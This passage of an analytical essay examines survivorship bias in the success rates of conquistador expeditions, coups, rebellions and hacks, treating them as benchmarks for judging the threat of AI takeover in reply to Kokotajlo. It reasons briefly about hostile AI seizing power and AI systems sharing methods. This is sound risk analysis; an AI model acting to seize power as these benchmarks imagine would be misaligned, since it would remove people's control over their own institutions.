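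Some historians now deliberately write about the failures. According to Penguin's page for Simon Park's *Wreckers*, looking only at the voyages of Columbus, Vasco da Gama and Magellan distorts the past, since many explorers ended up as castaways. Readers who know only the heroic versions could learn a lot from the book, but they couldn't get a success rate from it, because a collection of disasters also selects its cases by outcome.

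### What counts as a failure?

The 35% depends on several choices that a reasonable person could make differently.

| Way of counting | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish attempts, as coded above | 6 | 17 | 35% |
| Count Pizarro's two earlier voyages down the coast as failures | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Count only the conquest of an empire as success | 2 | 17 | 12% |
| Leave out the four expeditions that found no rich state to conquer | 6 | 13 | 46% |
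| Count each territory once, by whether the Spanish had won it by 1546 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Count only attacks on large settled societies not yet under Spanish rule | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Count only attacks on the Aztec and Inca empires before other Spaniards had taken over | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Add the Portuguese, and treat holding a port as conquest | 9 | 23 | 39% |

Kokotajlo's defence amounts to counting two successes in two attempts. The empire Coronado hoped to conquer didn't exist, so his failure is little evidence of how well such an empire would have defended itself. Alvarado reached Quito too late to show whether he could have taken it from the Incas.

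A captain setting out from Cuba or Panama couldn't know whether there was an empire ahead of him. For him, finding nothing was one of the main ways to fail, and his chance of ending up like Cortés was closer to 12% than to 100%. The risk to the rulers of a large state in the Americas depended on how often a state like theirs survived an attack, so the relevant figure for them was the 71%.

The rulers' question is the closer parallel to AI takeover, because a hostile AI wouldn't have to search for a civilisation first. Leaving out the expeditions that found nothing is therefore fair for Kokotajlo's purposes, and it helps his argument a good deal. But the 71% rests on only seven attempts, three of them by the Montejos in Yucatán. It also depends on which societies count as large and settled. Lavender describes powerful chiefdoms where Soto travelled, and the Calusa, who drove away Ponce de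 León, had a king who collected tribute across southern Florida. Adding those two expeditions lowers the success rate to five in nine, or 56%.

The territory count has a different problem, which is that it ignores any number of earlier failures once an expedition succeeds. Yucatán counts as one win even though the Spanish gave up there twice. This is the right count for judging whether a determined group of attackers will eventually succeed. But anyone using a single expedition, such as Cortés's, as a threat benchmark needs the success rate per attempt.

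Afonso, Kokotajlo's third conqueror, qualifies only if holding a port counts as conquest. If it doesn't, the three Portuguese failures drop out of the count too. If it does, Afonso's own record is three successes and one failure. Kokotajlo wrote that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso was defeated at Aden that year. Without Aden, the Portuguese never properly closed the Red Sea, one of the main routes by which spices reached the Mediterranean.

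In Asia, too, the record of failures depends on which states Europeans chose to attack. The Portuguese had a few ships and about a thousand men, and they mostly didn't attack the great land empires. According to Boffins Books' summary, the political scientist J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* attributes European expansion before the nineteenth century partly to "deference to strong Asian and African polities". When the Portuguese deferred to a strong state, they left no failed attempt to count. So the short list of Portuguese defeats doesn't tell us how a serious attempt to conquer Ming China would have gone, although the two small clashes off its coast suggest it might have gone badly.

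### Losers with the same advantages and handicaps

Kokotajlo was impressed that his conquerors won while knowing very little about the places they attacked. The losers were often just as ignorant.

Narváez is a useful comparison because he had a similar background to Cortés. He had helped to conquer Cuba, and he led the force that the governor sent to arrest Cortés in Mexico. He planned to sail from Cuba across the Gulf of Mexico to a river on its western shore. In The American Scholar's account, nearly a quarter of his settlers had already deserted in Santo Domingo, and a hurricane had killed 60 more. His pilot then landed near Tampa Bay and believed they had missed the river by at most 45 miles, when it was 1,500 miles away by land.

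Narváez sent the ships ahead and marched 300 people north. The crews searched for the marchers for a year and never found them. The marchers built five rafts and drifted as far as Texas, where most of those left died of hunger and exposure. Narváez was sleeping on a raft when the wind blew it out to sea. The last four survivors walked into Spanish-held Mexico in 1536.

Cortés also set out with little more than rumours, but his were true. Lavender describes the legend of seven golden cities founded by bishops who had fled the Moors, and the hope of treasure like Mexico's and Peru's that drew Soto and Coronado north. Learning quickly may make up for not knowing how to deal with an empire one has already found, but a reader who knows only about Cortés could conclude that it makes up for ignorance in general.

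The successful conquerors' feuds also look less serious when compared with those in failed expeditions. *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* explains that a captain could usually count on his men when they faced a serious threat or expected great wealth, but that they rebelled or split up when an expedition was going badly. The early campaigns into Paraguay broke into factions that fought each other and deposed or even killed their governors. This supports Kokotajlo's guess that the successful conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. It also weakens the hope that rival AIs would be disunited at the crucial moment, since the prospect of winning seems to have held these groups together.

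The effect of experience is harder to judge. Kokotajlo thought it explained much of the conquerors' cunning, and *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* says that colonists wanted a veteran of the Indies as leader. It presents Mendoza, a nobleman who came straight from Spain with 1,300 settlers, as an example of what could happen without one.

But most of the captains in the table who failed were veterans too. Ponce de León had led the conquest of Puerto Rico, Montejo had served under Cortés, and Almagro, Soto and Gonzalo Pizarro had taken part in the conquest of Peru. Between them, these five, Narváez and Alvarado led eight of the 11 Spanish failures. Experience may have improved a captain's chances, but it didn't make him likely to succeed wherever he went.

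Some of these men won in one place and lost in another. Alvarado conquered much of highland Guatemala and then lost a large part of his force in the snow on the way to Quito. Afonso took Malacca and failed at Aden two years later. Even Cortés had trouble repeating his success. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* reports that when he returned to Mexico in 1526, people there had thought he was dead, and others controlled the government. A threat benchmark therefore has to measure more than a conqueror's ability.

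His tactics don't separate winners from losers very well either. Capturing the emperor followed what *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* describes as the standard Spanish approach since the conquest of the Canary Islands, which was to seize the local ruler and then govern through him and his nobles. The chroniclers treated such captures as a normal step in a conquest. Soto also took chiefs hostage as he marched, which got him food and porters but no empire. The method worked best where one captive could give orders to millions of people.

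### What historians say about the great conquerors

Kokotajlo set out to answer how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive Indigenous empires. Specialists have been trying to get rid of that question for more than 20 years, and Dyck calls it misleading. The eight books he reviews belong to or draw on the New Conquest History, which uses sources in Indigenous languages and gives much more attention to the people who fought alongside the Spanish.

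Its best-known book is Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Restall rejects the idea that a handful of adventurers led by great men conquered the Americas. Many of the conquerors were Black Africans, and many more were Indigenous. He also argues that the conquest was still unfinished at the end of the sixteenth century. On that view, some of the six successes in the table look incomplete. In Guatemala, for instance, the Kaqchikel Maya helped Alvarado and then rose against him twice.

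Restall goes further in his later book about Cortés. HistoryNet reports his view that Cortés was "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and survived a civil war among Indigenous peoples. Kirkus Reviews, describing the same book, calls Cortés a shrewd politician who worked his alliances skilfully. Both descriptions could be true if Cortés was a poor general but a good diplomat, which would be close to Kokotajlo's view, since he put a lot of weight on diplomacy.

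Much of the evidence for Cortés's genius comes from Cortés himself, which gives historians another reason to distrust it. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, notes that Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's secretary and chaplain, based his influential early account of the conquest largely on Cortés's letters to the king. Failed captains also wrote self-serving letters, but fewer people had a reason to turn those letters into books.

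If historians are right that Cortés was, as Stefan Rinke puts it in one of the books Dyck reviews, a "typical representative" of the minor gentry who went to the Americas to get rich, then the captains who failed were typical too. If men of similar ability mostly failed, the difference came largely from where they went, who helped them and how lucky they were. An AI with Cortés's ability would need those things as well, so the argument about AI does not become more alarming just because bringing down an empire took no rare talent.

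According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman argues more broadly that Europeans had no real technological advantage over Asia until the eighteenth century, and that the Ottomans threatened Europe more than Europe threatened Asia. Small bands of semi-private adventurers carried out most of Europe's overseas expansion. In North Africa, by contrast, the Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and large sums of money and gained little.

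Whole armies were too small to win in North Africa, although a few hundred men were enough in Peru, so we can learn little about what a conquest needs from the size of the winning force unless we also know whom it attacked. Sharman's thesis has gaps, though. StrategyPage complains that he doesn't properly explain how the British built a large territorial empire in India during the eighteenth century.

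### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett and other readers persuaded Kokotajlo to add a caveat about disease, which Kokotajlo later withdrew. Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason for the Spanish victories. He pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa, where people had some immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century, and that historians often give quinine, a malaria drug, much of the credit for the conquests that followed. Kokotajlo replied that if sickness had kept Europeans out of Africa for so long, this would support his own argument, because their failure there would not be evidence against the power of their weapons and cunning.

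Kokotajlo and Barnett also disagreed about how much an epidemic weakens a state. Kokotajlo reasoned that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, a small force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo believed the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to half of the population.

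Before reading a 1,400-page history of both conquests, Kokotajlo published his predictions. He was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. After reading it, he concluded that the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. Cortés had in effect ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. He was driven out by a revolt that began after his men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away, so the revolt might never have happened. Smallpox also killed his allies as well as his enemies.

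The timing makes it hard to believe that smallpox explains everything. But Kokotajlo was reading a history by William Prescott, the nineteenth-century writer whose "ghosts" Dyck wants to exorcise. Prescott's tradition presents brave and resourceful Europeans as the main actors, so a reader who relies on him will probably think Cortés's chances were good. One commenter warned Kokotajlo that the book was out of date and recommended Restall. Kokotajlo thought the newer books looked more slanted, but he was interested in reading them.

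Even if we accept his estimate, it covers nearly the same range as the success rates we get by counting expeditions in different ways. If Cortés had a 10% chance of victory, he won against long odds. If his chance was above 50%, his abilities and resources were probably enough to defeat the Aztecs, at least with the allies he found there.

Cortés's Indigenous allies made up about 99% of his army in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo sees recruiting them as the essence of conquest. Dyck reports that Restall now dislikes the phrase "native allies" because many local leaders themselves formed the alliances with the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down Tenochtitlan and found the Spaniards useful for that. Another book Dyck reviews says the conquest in Guatemala was as "much (and at times more) an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one".

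If Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans, then his 500 men built an army of 100,000 and are a fair benchmark for what a small, persuasive group can do. But if they recruited him, his men joined a war that a large power was already prepared to fight. Both descriptions are partly true. The Tlaxcalans got their victory in 1521 and kept a favoured status afterwards, but the Spanish broke treaties with their allies and ended up ruling the whole region.

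Mendoza's expedition suggests how much difference an alliance could make. Most of his 1,300 settlers died within a year. The survivors fled upriver to the country of the Guaraní, who were under constant attack from their neighbours and thought the Spaniards could help them. Though fewer and weaker than the original party, the survivors founded Asunción with Guaraní support and became fairly prosperous, according to *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion*.

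Having allies didn't guarantee success. Coronado took several hundred and Almagro took thousands, and both returned with nothing. Cortés and Pizarro had help from people who knew the country, but they also attacked states that had a ruler to capture, a tribute system to take over and enemies who were already angry. Pizarro also benefited from an Inca civil war. There are so few cases, and so many of these advantages occurred together, that nobody can say how much each one contributed.

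### Pizarro learned from Cortés

The two greatest successes also weren't independent. Pizarro talked to Cortés before he set out and used a similar strategy, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. So Pizarro's victory is weaker evidence about how often such expeditions succeed than a second conquest by someone who had never heard of the first. But it is good evidence that a method could work twice against opponents who didn't know about it, and AI systems that share information might well have the same advantage.

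Conquerors copied one another, which helps to explain why they came from one region and period. Spain and Portugal were sending hundreds of armed men across oceans to seize land while most other states weren't, so even with a modest success rate, most of the famous overseas conquerors would have been Spanish or Portuguese. Kokotajlo thought that so many exceptional commanders were unlikely to have been born in one small area at the same time, so he looked for an advantage that they shared. The number of attempts can't explain the success rate, and he was right to want a reason for it, because a success rate of a third is remarkably high for parties of a few hundred people invading places where they were vastly outnumbered.

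Many of the failures also depended on Cortés's victory. *Patterns in Spanish Overseas Expansion* credits it with inspiring a dramatic increase in the number of expeditions over roughly the next 25 years. Several captains in the table hoped to find another Mexico or Peru. If Cortés had lost, some of them might have stayed at home, and there would be fewer successes and failures.

Cortés came close to losing on the night in 1520 when he fled Tenochtitlan. In Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, the historian Fernando Cervantes says the Aztecs could have finished off the Spaniards "then and there", and that most Spaniards would then have just gone home.

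## How does the success rate of coups change when failures and foiled plots are counted?

The longest list of failed coups, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, covers every country from 1945 to early 2026. It contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Plotters therefore succeeded in 54% of attempts, but in only 41% of cases when the conspiracies are also counted.

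Both figures are probably too high for a typical person who wants to overthrow a government, because many plots leave no record and most people with poor odds never try.

Researchers didn't always count failed coups. Powell (2012) points out in *Coups and Conflict* that a well-known 1990 study of poverty and coups left failed attempts out of its main analysis, on the grounds that there is no such thing as "half a coup". A later study using the same data also left them out.

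### What researchers count as a coup

The Cline Center sorts events by outcome (realized coup, failed attempt or conspiracy) and by who started them. The initiators include soldiers, rebels and sitting leaders who seize power they aren't entitled to. It classes the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup".

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) uses a narrower definition. The plotters must belong to the military or another part of the state elite, and they must openly and illegally try to remove the country's chief executive. This rules out rebellions, foreign invasions, mass protests and power grabs by sitting leaders. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, 227 of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, or just under 50%.

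Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters remove the leader for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters had installed the government they wanted, but outsiders rarely know what plotters want. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they added it to their data straight away and promised to code the outcome within a week.

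Counting only coups by the military can create survivorship bias. Civilians in the government begin many coups, and the army decides later whether to join them. Researchers who use this definition will tend to include the attempts that succeed with the army's help and miss those that fail without it. Powell and Thyne give the example of Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose 1962 attempt failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army.

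### From plot to lasting control

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the international press often ignores them, and because governments have a motive to invent them as an excuse for arresting opponents. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Nobody had tried to take power, and it is unclear whether anyone would have.

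These are good reasons to distrust reports of plots, but leaving plots out changes what the success rate means. Every successful coup began as a plot, so a rate that counts only open attempts gives the chance of success for people who have already found allies, kept the secret and not backed out. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 events from earlier researchers' lists because nobody had openly moved to seize control. The table shows how the rate changes with those events included.

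| What the denominator includes | Successes | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, attempts only | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| Cline Center, attempts and recorded conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Powell and Thyne, open attempts | 227 | 457 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, with the 167 rejected events added as failures | 227 | 624 | 36% |

Some governments invent plots, which makes the success rates that count foiled plots too low. If half of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies never existed, the 41% success rate should be 46%. But missing plots probably matter more. A conspiracy usually gets into the record because someone informs on it, confesses or goes on trial, so a plot that a few officers discuss privately and then drop is unlikely to be recorded. If there were one unrecorded plot for each of the 281 recorded ones, the success rate would fall to 33%.

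Experts can describe the same ruler's history differently depending on what they count as a coup attempt. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than 30 years and set up many rival security forces to protect himself. A report for the US Army War College concluded that these forces hadn't prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell objects that the report counted plots nobody had acted on, and describes the would-be plotters as deterred.

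The success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or plotters. In Ghana in 1979, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup. Mutinous soldiers freed him about three weeks later, and he took power. This case gives a success rate of 50% if one counts attempts and 100% if one counts plotters.

A stricter test of success lowers the success rate. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) counts a coup as successful only if the new rulers last a month, rather than a week. Even a month is much shorter than the lasting control people usually have in mind when they worry about a takeover.

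Rulers who try to hold on to office succeed much more often than people who try to overthrow them. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu's doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, lists 110 attempts by leaders to stay on after they should have handed over power. Of these attempts, 87 (79%) succeeded, and the leaders tended to last longer afterwards than those who came in by a coup. The Cline Center counts this sort of event, which is one likely reason why its success rate for attempts is slightly higher than Powell and Thyne's.

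### Later searches found mostly failures

An earlier version of the Cline Center's data, which ran to the end of 2023, had exactly 1,000 events. The current version has 161 more.

| Version | Successes | Failed attempts | Conspiracies | Success rate, attempts | Success rate, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 443 | 352 | 205 | 56% | 44% |
| To early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
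| Net change | 29 | 56 | 76 | 34% | 18% |

Successes made up 44% of the first thousand events but only 18% of the net additions. Some of the additions are new coups from 2024 and 2025, but according to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of the 161 came from reviewing other researchers' work. Of these, 66 were events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 came from another dataset, Colpus.

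This is what we would expect if researchers record a larger share of successes than of failures. A change of government is hard to miss, so the first researchers to draw up a list find nearly all of the successes, and those who search harder find mainly failures and plots. But adding the 66 discarded events also partly reflects a broader definition of a coup, since Powell and Thyne knew about them and had decided that they weren't coups.

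The Cline Center also requires at least two sources for each event. This keeps rumours off the list, but it probably excludes more failures than successes, because a plot in a small country might get only one newspaper report, while a new president would always get more.

Powell and Thyne tested their own list for this kind of bias by checking whether the events that earlier researchers had listed, but that they couldn't confirm, clustered in particular regions or decades. Unconfirmed events were somewhat more common in regions that Western media cover less, but the differences weren't statistically significant. This result is reassuring about events that at least one researcher had heard of, but the test can't detect failed coups that nobody listed.

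### Plotters choose their moment

Even a perfect list of coup attempts would be misleading, because officers who see little chance of winning mostly do nothing rather than risk prison, exile or death.

Suppose 1,000 officers would like to overthrow their governments. A coup would have a 2% chance of success for 900 of them and a 60% chance for the other 100. If only those 100 act, about 60 will succeed, and historians will record a success rate of about 60%. If all 1,000 had acted, about 78 would have succeeded, a rate of about 8%.

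Zhu sets out the plotter's decision with a standard formula. A successful coup is worth B to the plotter, a failed one costs C, and the chance of success is p. The coup is worth attempting if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

Since nobody can measure how good success would be (B) or how bad failure would be (C), Zhu treats them as roughly equal and concludes that plotters probably want at least a 50% chance. The threshold depends heavily on that assumption. Plotters should want a 75% chance if failure is three times as bad as success is good, but 25% is enough if success is three times as good as failure is bad. An officer who expects the president to purge him has less to lose by trying. Zhu cites Idi Amin, who overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command.

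A 50% threshold doesn't fit the results well either. Zhu counts 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023 in Powell and Thyne's updated data, of which 49.9% succeeded. If plotters acted only when their chances were above 50%, and judged those chances correctly, the overall success rate would be above 50% too. So many plotters either accept worse odds or overestimate their chances.

There is better evidence of selection in Zhu's comparison of different kinds of government. A country-year is one country in one year.

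| Type of government | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personal dictatorship | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

Military governments face coup attempts about seven times as often as democracies do, but about the same share of attempts succeed against each. Plotters in democracies probably rarely get a good opportunity and mostly wait for one, so the similar success rates don't show that a democracy is as easy to overthrow as a junta. But democracies may also face fewer attempts because their officers have less reason to want a coup, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

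Zhu fitted two equations together, using data from 1950 to 2019. The first estimates whether a coup attempt will take place in a given country and year, based on the type of government, income, recent economic performance, political violence and past coups. The second estimates whether an attempt will succeed, and leaves out past coups.

The model also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on whether plotters attempt a coup and those on whether it succeeds. A hidden split in the army, for instance, might both encourage plotters to act and help them win. If plotters can judge their odds, this correlation should be positive.

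Zhu found a positive correlation in both versions of the model. It was 0.90 when the model used the number of past coups, and 0.39, which was only weakly significant, when it used the time since the last one. Compared with dominant-party rule, military government raised the estimated yearly chance of an attempt by 7.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.8 in the second.

A rough calculation that ignores the measured differences between countries shows how much the correlation matters. It assumes that attempts occur in 4.3% of country-years and that half succeed, as in Zhu's data. With no correlation, a coup launched in a randomly chosen country and year would also have a 50% chance of success. That chance would fall to about 21% with a correlation of 0.39 and about 3% with a correlation of 0.90, although the list of attempts would look the same in all three cases.

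Both the 3% and the 21% are uncertain estimates. Zhu's model separates the decision to attempt a coup from its outcome by assuming that past coups affect whether people try but not whether they succeed. That is doubtful, because a president who has survived two coups will probably have changed his guards.

Some results from Powell's earlier study of coup attempts and outcomes in 151 countries between 1962 and 2008 suggest that plotters are worse at judging their odds than the formula assumes. Some rulers split their ground forces into separate organisations so that no one group could easily take over. The estimated chance of a coup succeeding fell from 77% in a country with few such organisations (the 20th percentile) to 22% in one with many (the 80th). Yet the extra forces had no clear effect on how often people attempted coups, although plotters who judged their odds well should have made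 fewer attempts.

This evidence has its own weaknesses. The result for success rests on 141 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to build rival forces, which could hide any deterrent effect those forces have. Powell says he models attempts and outcomes jointly, but the notes to his tables describe logistic regressions, so it is unclear how fully the printed estimates correct for selection.

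### One rate for the whole world

About 50% of coup attempts worldwide have succeeded, but the rate varies widely between countries. In Zhu's table of the countries with the most attempts, plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti, 8 of 12 in each of Syria and Thailand, 7 of 20 in Argentina, 6 of 17 in Sudan and none of 13 in Venezuela.

Much of this could be luck. If every attempt had a 50% chance, a country with 13 attempts would see nine or more successes about 13% of the time. The ten countries other than Venezuela differ about as much as we would expect if a coin toss had settled each attempt. Venezuela is harder to explain this way, since all 13 of its attempts failed, and that would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 times.

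Even Venezuela's zero depends on what counts as a coup. In January 1958 the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled during an uprising that included part of the armed forces, and a junta took over, which many histories call a coup.

So the table gives only weak evidence that success rates differ among most of these countries. Even if the rates are similar, some of these governments may still be harder to overthrow than others. Plotters in a well-defended country may wait for a rare opportunity, and so succeed about as often as plotters in a badly defended one.

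The global rate also leaves out countries where nobody tries. Powell and Thyne found attempts in 94 states up to 2010, and the 11 countries in Zhu's table account for nearly a third of all attempts since 1950. South Africa has had none over that period, so its success rate is undefined, not zero. Anyone who uses a successful coup leader as a threat benchmark for such a country is applying a success rate from countries that plotters chose because they looked vulnerable.

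### Rebel groups that failed early

Coup plotters usually strike in a capital city, where journalists will notice. Rebellions often start in remote countryside, and many end before anyone reports on them.

The political scientist Janet Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins*, tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986 and counted 16. Only four became a serious threat to the government: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks* (Larson and Lewis, 2014) defines a viable group as one with at least 100 troops and a base inside the country for at least three months.

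By Lewis's count, a new rebel group had a 25% chance of becoming viable. A researcher who relied on Correlates of War, a widely used dataset, would find only one Ugandan group after 1986, the Lord's Resistance Army, and would get 100%. A more detailed dataset from Uppsala and Oslo includes seven of the 16 groups. If those seven include all four viable groups, the rate would be 57%, and the dataset recorded only 25% of the groups that didn't become viable.

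The standard datasets miss these groups because they include a conflict only once the news media have recorded at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Groups that fail early rarely kill that many people. The datasets also record surviving groups late. The Lord's Resistance Army formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates the start of its conflict to 1993. Lewis reviewed 189 statistical articles on the outbreak of civil conflict in leading journals and found that 147 relied on datasets with this kind of gap.

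Larson and Lewis explain that Uganda's amnesty for rebels who give up violence helped fill the gap in the evidence there, because former fighters could speak freely about groups that had left almost no written trace. Most countries have no such amnesty. Larson and Lewis quote a historian of Latin American guerrillas who had to leave out most of the movements of the 1960s because they ended too early to leave enough evidence.

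In its first days, the Lord's Resistance Army was much like the other 15 groups, a small band with few weapons that tried to win over villagers, often with songs. It went on to fight for two decades, but three-quarters of the groups that began in much the same way collapsed almost immediately. Someone who used only the Lord's Resistance Army as a threat benchmark might therefore wrongly conclude that a few poorly armed people are enough to start a long war.

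Lewis also expects few rebellions to begin where the state hears quickly about what is going on in the villages, because would-be rebels there know that they will probably be caught. Her 25% figure therefore applies to people who thought rural Uganda was a promising place to try.

Becoming viable also falls far short of taking power, which none of the 16 groups managed. Her count begins just after Yoweri Museveni's rebel army took control of the country in 1986. Starting a few years earlier would add at least that success, along with any groups from the same period that failed.

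## How often do hacks fail, and do secret successes offset unseen failures?

Most hacking attempts fail if we count every probe and phishing email, but groups that keep trying often get in somewhere. Nobody has an overall success rate for hacks to compare with the roughly 50% for coups. Failed coups in a capital city usually make the news, but a failed hack may leave only a line in a log file, and successful spying may leave no more than that.

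Famous hacks are a poor sample because a hack usually has to succeed and then become public before anyone can write about it. Security researchers found Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, in 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside its target. In 2015, Reuters reported that the United States had also tried a version of Stuxnet on North Korea's nuclear programme, but failed because its agents couldn't reach the central machines. Writers often cite Stuxnet as an impressive hack but rarely mention the failed attack on North Korea.

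Most failures get even less attention. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly British government study by DSIT and the Home Office, includes an interview with a large travel company. The company said criminals spent 12 months researching one employee, then nearly stole half a million pounds through fraudulent calls or voice messages. The company stayed anonymous, so the criminals will probably never appear on a list of failed hackers.

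### What counts as one hack?

Suppose a criminal group spends a year trying to steal customer databases from 20 companies. It probes their servers 200,000 times and sends their staff 10,000 phishing messages. It breaks into computers 40 times, at 12 of the companies, and steals four databases, each from a different company.

| Unit | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 200,000 | 0.002% |
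| Phishing message | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Intrusion | 40 | 10% |
| Campaign against one company | 20 | 20% |
| Criminal group | 1 | 100% |

The first four rows divide the same four thefts by different numbers. In the last row, the group counts as successful because it stole something. The rate also depends on the definition of success, and would be 60% per company if breaking into any computer were enough.

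For a threat benchmark, the campaign is usually the best unit to count. If a group wants to steal a company's database, each phishing message is only a step towards that, and a campaign can have a high success rate even when each message has a low one. If each message has a 0.1% chance of fooling someone, independently of the others, then 1,000 messages have a 63% chance of fooling at least one person, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Real messages aren't independent, since one good filter may block them all. But repetition still helps hackers far more than it helped the conquistadors, because a captain who lost his men in Florida couldn't quickly mount another expedition.

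It can also be hard to say who made an attempt, because some groups break into many organisations and pass the access on to others. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* that 30% of its ransomware-related cases in 2025 began with an earlier break-in. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The median time between the first break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

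When one group breaks into an organisation and a second group carries out the rest of the attack, anyone who credits the second group with the whole attack will overestimate what it can do by itself. Counting attempts only from the moment the second group gets access also leaves out all the organisations that the first group failed to break into.

### What decoys can measure

Researchers can observe failed attacks directly by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system that looks real and records what attackers do. In May 2025, the decoy in *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) received 12,224 connection attempts over SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer. Attackers logged in 2,008 times and failed 9,292 times, a success rate of about 18%. The other 924 connections appear in neither figure. Most sessions lasted less than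 five seconds, which suggests that automated scripts made most of the connections.

We can't conclude that 18% of login attempts on real computers succeed, because a decoy's owner decides how easy it is to enter. *An Attack-Driven Incident Response and Defense System (ADIRDS)* (2025) describes a fake business website that was deliberately weakened in stages. The site began with ordinary accounts that had weak passwords, then gained an administrator's account with a weak password, and finally let visitors browse the configuration files.

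Over 35 days, that website received 27,175 visits, and the researchers identified 38 attacking IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). If one intruder had succeeded, the success rate would have been 2.6% per attacking address but 0.004% per visit. The imitation of a ship's network in *Salty Seagull* (2025) collected 175,290 log entries from 9,054 addresses in a month, or about 19 per address. Even the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one person can use thousands of hijacked machines.

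Decoys are good at recording low-effort, indiscriminate attacks. They probably miss most serious attacks, because a spy who wants a particular ministry's files has no reason to break into a fake business.

### Surveys and investigators' files

The British survey covers real organisations, whether or not they had called in an investigator. It ran between August and December 2025 and covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses. In the previous 12 months, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, including attacks that their defences had stopped. Of those businesses, 19% (about 8% of all businesses) had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or temporary loss of access to files.

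The 19% is a rate per business, so the rate per attack must be far lower. Among the affected businesses, 29% noticed breaches or attacks at least once a week. One large company said it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. If a single attempt got through and did some damage, the company would count toward the 19%, even if it stopped more than 50,000 others that year.

Besides 19%, an analyst could treat 44% or 7% from the same survey as a success rate. Of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 44% were victims of cyber crime. But DSIT and the Home Office count a phishing email as a crime if a member of staff engaged with it or if the sender aimed it at that particular organisation or person, so an email that everybody ignored can qualify. Only 3% of all businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, which is about 7% of those that noticed a breach or attack.

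The telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 31,000 security incidents for its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), of which more than 22,000, or about 71%, were confirmed data breaches. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromised a system or its data, and a breach as an incident that definitely exposed data to someone with no right to it. The 71% is therefore the share of successful attacks of some kind that exposed data. It excludes failed attempts, such as emails that a filter blocked.

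Verizon also relies on organisations that choose to share their data. One of them, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, has contributed for 13 years (*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but its sample is narrower still because clients usually call an investigator after they have found or suspected a break-in. Its files can help show what intruders do once they are inside, but not how many never got in.

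Businesses tend not to report minor attacks, so these companies are unlikely to hear of them. In the British survey, only 40% of affected businesses reported their most disruptive breach or attack to anyone outside the organisation. Of those that did not, 72% said it wasn't significant enough.

In the survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. DSIT and the Home Office warn that a survey of this size can't reliably measure rare, very expensive incidents, which are the ones people worried about AI most want to know about.

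### Criminals' own records

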